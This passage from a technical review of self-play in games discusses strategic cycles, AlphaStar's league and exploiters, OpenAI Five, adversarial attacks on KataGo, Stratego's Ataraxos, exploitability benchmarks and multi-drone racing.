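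Most games involve both skill and cycles, and early in training there is usually more skill to gain than there are cycles to avoid. Patwa expects that checkpoints might improve robustness in longer runs. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a policy trained against checkpoints could be part of fewer cycles but still win fewer games against a rule-based player. Every past champion in Core War was the winner of a full search, so there was probably more to learn from playing it than from playing a half-trained checkpoint.

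### New strategies and better execution

Longer training can give agents new strategies or make them better at the ones they already have. In the best-known example of new strategies, a 2019 OpenAI experiment by Baker and others, teams of hiders and seekers learned through self-play in a simulated world with movable objects. According to *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report that revisits the experiment, the hiders began to build shelters after about 25 million episodes, and the seekers began to use ramps to get into them after about 100 million. The hiders also learned to defend against ramps.

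Each strategy countered the one before, as in Running With Scissors, where deceiving a scout could help only after scouting had appeared. A seeker has no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to climb into. If training had stopped at 50 million episodes, building shelters would have looked like the final strategy.

These stages look more like a progression than a cycle, because a hider that puts the ramps out of reach and then builds a shelter would presumably still beat a seeker that can only chase.

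The number of episodes needed depends on the learner as well as the game. In the new version, the players are a pretrained AI model that writes down lessons after each round of five games and reads them before the next. Its hiders had built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and its seekers had used a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). These strategies appeared in the same order as in 2019. But the 2019 agents learned from scratch, while the new model's pretraining had already covered what ramps are for and probably included accounts of the original experiment.

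In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a large collection of games in simulated 3D worlds. They saved 13 checkpoints of their final agent and played every pairing at hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Later checkpoints were generally better at both hiding and seeking, with no sign that the agent had forgotten how to beat earlier versions. The two roles improved in turns, with hiding getting better for a while as seeking stood still, and then the reverse.

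The agent had never trained on hide-and-seek or against these checkpoints. It had practised other games against agents from earlier generations, and some of those games rewarded it for seeing another player. The result therefore shows that training can continue for a long time without cycling if the games are varied, but it is weaker evidence about long self-play in a single game.

Thirteen checkpoints could also miss a fast cycle. Suppose someone saved seven checkpoints, 64 steps apart, from the disc game described earlier. The agent would turn slightly more than a full circle between checkpoints, so each checkpoint would beat all the earlier ones. The results would look like steady progress, even though the agent had gone around the disc six times. Saving checkpoints at irregular intervals would make this mistake less likely.

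To tell new strategies from better execution, someone has to look at how the agents play. Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of their fourth and fifth generations:

- In capture the flag, both agents could reach the opponent's base and take the cube that served as a flag. The older agent often failed to find its way home, while the newer one usually succeeded. This is better execution of the same strategy.
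- As a hider, the older agent moved around almost at random. The newer one moved away from the seeker, often going up a ramp to the far side of a platform, which is a new strategy.
- In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere. The older agent picked up a sphere at random, while the newer one took the yellow sphere from its opponent. Neither deliberately went for purple, the colour that beats yellow.

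Agents can also change strategy without getting stronger. In a task where the agent could use either of two spheres, later checkpoints increasingly avoided the one the other player sought, but their average reward against copies of themselves stayed about the same.

Stooke and colleagues kept training the fourth generation for as long as they trained the fifth, but the fifth still did better, so more training time alone did not explain its progress. Each new generation both faced additional opponents and learned from the best agent of the previous one, so the comparison can't show how much the opponents contributed.

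### When training narrows variety

In Core War, as training continued over more rounds, the champions of 96 independent runs became more similar in their results against human-written programs, although their source code remained as different as before. Some of this similarity may simply reflect improvement, because two programs that beat most opponents will have similar results. The trend was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs.

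*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) suggests that self-play may suppress variety. The study evolved small neural networks that adjust the moves proposed by a fixed chess model. When the opponent was the same chess model, at equal or greater strength, the evolved networks reached 100% agreement with the model's choices within 7 to 13 generations, which means they had in effect stopped adjusting its moves. Against Stockfish, a different chess engine set to a similar strength, agreement stayed near 31%.

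The opponents never learned, so this is a prediction about self-play rather than a test of it. The scoring also favoured the outcome, because agreement made up 60% of a network's score. It is also unclear what agreement measures. Resendez Prado defines it as matching the agent's own chess model, but reports 22.5% agreement for one such model with no evolved networks. A model always agrees with itself, so that figure must compare it with the opponent's model. If the other figures do the same, 100% is easy to reach when both sides use the same model and much harder otherwise, and the contrast with Stockfish is weak evidence about variety.

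Another result from the study is more relevant to training length. Resendez Prado compared ten runs in which the networks could also learn during each game with ten runs in which they could not. At first, the runs with learning were more alike than those without, but from generation 34 onwards they varied more. Stopping at generation 30 would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from stopping at generation 50. The final difference is uncertain, however. The estimated variance was 2.36 times as high with learning, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 6.35.

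### Searching for variety on purpose

Most of these experiments leave variety to chance. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, built it into the search. They used a large pretrained model to write programs for both sides of a pursuit game, and compared three ways of choosing which programs to keep:

- Plain self-play keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it.
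- Novelty search keeps every program that differs enough from those already stored, however badly it plays.
- The combined method also adds any program that is different enough. If a new program resembles a stored one, it replaces that program only if it plays better.

Under the combined method, a weak but unusual program never has to compete with the strongest one, so it survives and the model can build on it later. Across the three methods, the model produced programs that used simple rules, tree search and reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues report that plain self-play and the combined method both surpassed strong human-designed strategies, and that the combined method did best overall. They do not report that novelty search surpassed those strategies, which fits the finding in Goofspiel that variety helps less than checking which policies are useful.

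Plain self-play and the combined method also differ in how many opponents they store and what they show the model, so the benefit may not come from the search for variety alone. The novelty test compares the text of the programs. In Core War, programs remained different as text while their results became more alike, so a large archive may contain fewer distinct strategies than it appears to. A payoff table of the stored programs would help show how many it contains.

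Kumar and colleagues ran a cleaner test in Core War, changing only how each round's search stored its candidates. Their normal method groups candidate programs by how much memory they cover and how many parallel processes they start, then keeps the best program in each group. When they put all candidates into a single group, so that only the best overall survived, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds. Variety among the candidates therefore made the champions stronger, probably because an unusual program that was weak at first could be a good starting point for a strong one.

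## Large game-playing systems: cycles found, and self-play that worked without a population

In 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI each presented a program that could beat professional players at a complex computer game. Both programs trained against past opponents as well as current ones, but only DeepMind's also faced agents trained to find its weaknesses.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, started from a network that imitated human games. It then trained in a *league*, a growing collection of saved agents and agents that were still learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Twelve agents learned at once:

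- Three *main agents*, one for each playable race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the program saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
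- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The program sometimes reset these too.

An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. If it finds an early attack that beats the main agents, its saved copy stays in the league and the main agents have to learn to stop it. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

With so many past players, the choice of opponent matters. AlphaStar used *prioritised fictitious self-play*, in which agent A plays past opponent B with probability

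f(P(A beats B)) / Σ f(P(A beats C)), summed over all candidates C, where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

Suppose an agent beats 99 past opponents 95% of the time each, but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. With p = 2, each of the 99 has a weight of 0.0025 and the exploiter has a weight of 0.81. The agent then plays 77% of these games against the exploiter, compared with 1% if it chose opponents evenly. With even selection, the agent could do well on average while ignoring its one terrible matchup. Prioritising hard opponents brings training closer to the condition in the theorems on population size, which require a newcomer to beat every opponent.

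But an agent that always loses learns little, so main exploiters that were losing badly used f(x) = x(1 − x), which is largest for opponents they beat half the time.

The researchers tested parts of this design in a smaller setting, with one map and one race:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1,143 | About 70% |
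| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the mixture, since a gap of 21 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of only 53%. Including past opponents mainly kept the agent from forgetting how to beat its old versions. Playing only past versions produced a much weaker agent, which fits the results from the card game Big 2.

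Adding exploiters made a larger difference. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The researchers also scored each league's best mixture against another league's best mixture, and this score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. A league with exploiters trains more agents, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from the exploiters' role.

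### OpenAI Five's simpler mixture

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it played 80% of its training games against its current policy and 20% against past versions. Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and the program chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current policy beat version i, the program lowered that version's score:

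qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ), where N is the number of stored versions

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for some versions playing more often than others. On average, a version's score falls in proportion to the current policy's win rate against it, so versions that still often beat the current policy keep being chosen as opponents.

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It had no exploiters, so a large system could evidently reach that level without them. But one successful mixture isn't enough to tell whether 20% past play was too much or too little for the game.

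### Cycles among strong Go players

Cycles can occur even in Go, which should be easier for self-play than StarCraft or Dota because it has perfect information. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle in results from the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. One version of AlphaGo used only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used only its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, the policy version won every game against an older program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of theirs. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

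The 60% result is the least certain in the cycle, because a score of 60% is two standard errors from an even match only after about a hundred games. Both AlphaGo versions were also deliberately incomplete, so this cycle is not evidence about the strongest players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a new network only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and the attacker could use KataGo's network during its own search. They first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

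Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early under the computer rules for scoring. A simple ban on such passes stopped the trick completely. They then trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found something more serious. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. (Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack after the shape of the stones. The name has nothing to do with strategic cycles.)

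KataGo's strength depends on how many positions, or *visits*, it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker still beat it 97.3% of the time. The attacker nevertheless loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker transferred poorly to two other strong programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

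### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended network, and it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested networks with over twice as much of this defensive training. It found a new attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo repeatedly lets the attacker capture two stones. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports a new ring attack on a defended network as well:

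| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring attack, no defence | None | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained ring attack, network from May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Gift attack, network from December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| New ring attack on a defended network | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |

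The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. More search clearly helps, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Researchers also tried alternating between training attackers and training the defender against them, much as AlphaStar's league did with its main exploiters, but this defence also failed against new attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the original attack still worked against a Go program built on a vision transformer, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks, the type used by all the other vulnerable programs.

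Wang and colleagues did need more computing per percentage point of win rate against the defended network, and they consider it plausible that much more defensive training could make KataGo take too much computing to exploit.

### Do cycles really fade at the top?

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against part of the spinning-top hypothesis, the view that Go becomes mostly transitive among strong players. Suppose KataGo always beats an amateur, the amateur always beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo 97.3% of the time. The equilibrium of the three then uses KataGo and the attacker 34% of the time each and the amateur 32%, so Nash clustering would put all three in one cluster, with the amateur at the same level as a superhuman program.

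At 10 million visits, the attacker wins 72% of the time and the amateur's share falls to 18%. If the attacker won less than half its games, KataGo would beat both opponents and form the top cluster alone. A professional who could also beat the attacker would replace the amateur in the equilibrium. The size of the top cluster depends heavily on whether anybody has looked for an attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues built their Go samples from search programs on tiny boards, none of which had been trained to exploit a particular strong opponent.

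A weaker form of the hypothesis is still consistent with this result. Perfect information guarantees a top level of play that no cycle passes through, but KataGo hasn't reached it yet. Playing far better than any human is therefore poor evidence that a program has reached a level without cycles.

KataGo's weakness also differs from rock's weakness to paper, which is built into the game. KataGo loses because it misjudges a position. It usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A better network could correct that mistake without becoming worse at anything else. The Go cycle therefore looks more like the robots that forgot how to avoid walls than like rock-paper-scissors, except that KataGo had probably never learned the skill. Nothing in self-play led its opponents to build such positions, so longer self-play of the same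 kind might never have corrected the mistake.

### Stratego: superhuman play without a league

Stratego should be a much harder case for plain self-play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. Good play requires a lot of bluffing and randomising, and the theory predicts that unregularised learning will cycle in games that require this.

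DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, DeepNash, played well but did not reach the level of the best humans. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program that did. One network arranges the pieces, another moves them, and both learn from games the program plays against itself, without a league, exploiters or a store of past opponents.

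What prevents cycling is regularisation, the pull towards a reference policy described earlier. For moves, the reference picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The strength of the pull at training iteration t is

0.05 / t^0.3

The run lasted about 42,000 iterations, so the strength of the pull fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell by a factor of 20. This follows the condition for magnetic mirror descent that a weaker pull needs smaller steps, which seems to carry over to neural networks. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the pull too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

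Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network predicts what the hidden enemy pieces are. The program plays out 1,000 possible continuations, each 40 moves long, to estimate how good each move is, and then makes one more regularised update to its policy for that position alone. The search takes about 1.3 seconds and raises the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218.

If the search has no penalty for departing from the trained policy, the rating drops to 1,733, far below the program without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfits to quirks of the program's own network. The search models the opponent as playing like Ataraxos, so without the penalty it finds moves that beat Ataraxos but few other opponents. The same problem occurs in rock-paper-scissors when an agent best-responds to its latest copy, but here it occurs within the choice of a single move.

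Training the networks cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash used about 34 times as many games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate its cost at $3 million to $4.5 million.

### The Stratego matches

The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The series took three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, so he could have kept exploiting any weakness he found. He also earned $100 for every win. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

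The researchers also trained a program for Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, it beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. Niemeijer came closest, with 21 wins to its 26. Although he had then had 50 games to study a similar opponent, he lost a second series, against the version with search, by a wider margin, 14 wins to 31.

Sokota and colleagues looked for cycles in training by saving 22 checkpoints of the main Stratego program at equal intervals and playing 2,000 games between each pair. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones. The standard error of each average result is at most about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. A cycle much shorter than 2,000 iterations could still go undetected between checkpoints, as in the disc game.

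Ataraxos is the clearest counterexample to the idea that large games need large populations. It did use a running average of its recent weights when playing matches, which is a mild form of averaging over the past. But this average was only slightly better than the current network, or no better, depending on the stage of training. Its main benefit was reducing the variation in results between runs.

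### Why winning matches is not enough

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, yet a later OpenAI program called Rerun beat it over 98% of the time. A policy with a high win rate can therefore still be highly exploitable, because an opponent that nearly always beats it can exist even if none of thousands of human teams comes close. Rerun was a better player rather than a specialist attacker, so this is not an example of a cycle.

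KataGo's weakness stayed hidden in a similar way. Go players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before they did. Finding it took 2,223 GPU-days of training. Niemeijer's 20 games were a fair test of whether a brilliant human could find a weakness in Ataraxos, but a much weaker test of whether one exists. Training an attacker would be a better test, and it should be feasible because the code is public and Ataraxos needed only about 112 GPU-days for its self-play.

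Comparing checkpoints doesn't settle the question either. All 22 Ataraxos checkpoints come from one run and play in similar ways. A similar comparison of KataGo's checkpoints would probably also have looked like steady progress, because none of them played the ring attack. Most large projects publish even less comparison data, though AlphaStar's large payoff table is an exception.

These systems are also so expensive to train that the main result usually comes from one run. The Ataraxos researchers repeated some shorter comparisons with three random seeds, but the program that played the champion came from a single training run. That success proves that self-play can work in Stratego without a population, but not how often it would work or whether a league would have produced a program that is harder to exploit.

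### Comparisons with exact exploitability

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for somewhat smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues did this for Liar's Dice and four hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex. These games have between 6 million and 27 million decision points, far more than Kuhn or Leduc poker.

They compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods with four designed for games. The ordinary ones were magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy) and a variant of PPO. All three used self-play with a bonus for randomness, which pulls the policy towards uniform play. The other four were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, DeepNash's regularised method and a method based on minimising regret. Each method was tested with 50 settings per game and 10 million steps per run, and the five best settings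 were then run ten more times each.

The three ordinary methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's method came close in some games but usually did worse, and PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. Magnetic mirror descent reached an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, where 1 is the worst possible. The estimates come from trained opponents, so the true values may be higher. PSRO's exact exploitability was above 0.78 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and about 0.75 or worse in Abrupt Dark Hex for nine tenths of its settings.

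PSRO did sometimes find an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex. The first player in that game has a strategy that wins without randomness, whatever the second player does, so PSRO only had to find one good policy rather than the right mixture of many.

Earlier studies may have found PPO weak because of the settings they used. The best results came with a randomness bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. The same methods did much worse without enough regularisation, so these results are not a success for naive self-play.

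The comparison is less fair to PSRO than it looks, because 10 million steps are only enough to train a few separate policies. When Rudolph and colleagues trained each policy for 20 times as long, PSRO did even worse, presumably because the same number of steps then produced even fewer policies. PSRO and neural fictitious self-play also used Q-learning to find their best responses, while the winning methods used policy gradients, so the learning algorithm may explain some of the gap. The study tested only the original PSRO, not its many successors, and four of the five games it used are quite similar.

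Slow averaging is a more basic problem for fictitious play, though. Even with exact best responses and no neural network, its exploitability in Abrupt Dark Hex was still 0.19 after 512 rounds, while a regret-minimising method had reached 0.001.

Results from 2026 mostly refine this picture. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a policy-gradient method with exploitability at least 15% lower than that of PPO, magnetic mirror descent and two other methods, using about 5% more computation. *EMAgnet* identifies a weakness in pulling a policy towards uniform play in large games, where most actions are bad. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, players must walk to a square to choose a move and forfeit if they don't get there in time. A uniform pull kept pushing the agent to wander and forfeit. Once the pull was weak enough for the agent to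 stop forfeiting, it was too weak to make the agent mix its moves, and the agent settled near a single move.

*EMAgnet* instead pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent weights, which gradually stops including bad actions. The agent converged within about 2 million steps, while one version of the uniform pull hadn't started to learn after 7 million. The current policy kept circling near the equilibrium, and the running average was usually less exploitable. Averaging weights can work here because the networks come from nearby points in one run, unlike two separately trained networks, one that plays rock and one that plays paper.

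Fictitious play still performs best in at least one small game, Kuhn poker. *GARIP* (2026), which also uses a running average as its reference, compared methods there at their default settings. Fictitious play with exact best responses reached an exploitability of 0.043, compared with 0.076 for GARIP, 0.30 for DeepNash's method and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent. When each method used its best settings, the regularised ones tied, so their ranking at default settings mostly reflects how well those defaults suit the game. Exact best responses can be computed almost instantly in Kuhn poker, which removes the main drawback of fictitious play.

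### Drones that race strangers

Training against varied opponents has a clearer advantage when agents must face unfamiliar ones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race at up to 22 metres per second. One policy learned at a time. With probability 75%, its opponents were its own past checkpoints, with later ones more likely, and otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones. The other 16 came from different stages of a run in which four separate policies learned together.

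In 64,000 simulated four-drone races against mixed opponents, the league policy completed more of its races than policies from the other training schemes, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds. A policy trained only against its own checkpoints completed about 80% of the race distance on average and took 5.06 seconds per lap. Policies that had learned to fly alone were the fastest, at 4.93 seconds per lap, but crashed most often.

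Four drone-racing policies that trained together almost never hit one another, because each had settled into its own racing line. When four copies of one policy raced together, they completed only about 60% of the distance, because the policy had learned to avoid its three training partners rather than drones in general. Policies trained in a league or against past checkpoints both completed about 90% in the same test. With more drones, the league policy did better than the checkpoint-trained one, although it still fell to 56% with eight.

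The league policy finished all five of its real one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who completed 53% of the distance on average. Five races is a small sample. Schaepper finished all ten of his solo runs, so he probably crashed in the races because he was taking risks to catch up.

The league had an advantage in the simulated test because its training pool contained the same kinds of policy that it later raced against. The policy trained only on its own checkpoints had never raced against a drone that ignored the others. Some of the league's gain may therefore come from training against these types of opponent. The results also don't show a strategic cycle, since Geles and colleagues measured crashes and lap times, not which policy beats which. The game isn't zero-sum either, because a crash hurts both drones. The reckless solo flyers took first place more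 often than any other type, so the league policy might not be the best choice in a race where only winning counts.
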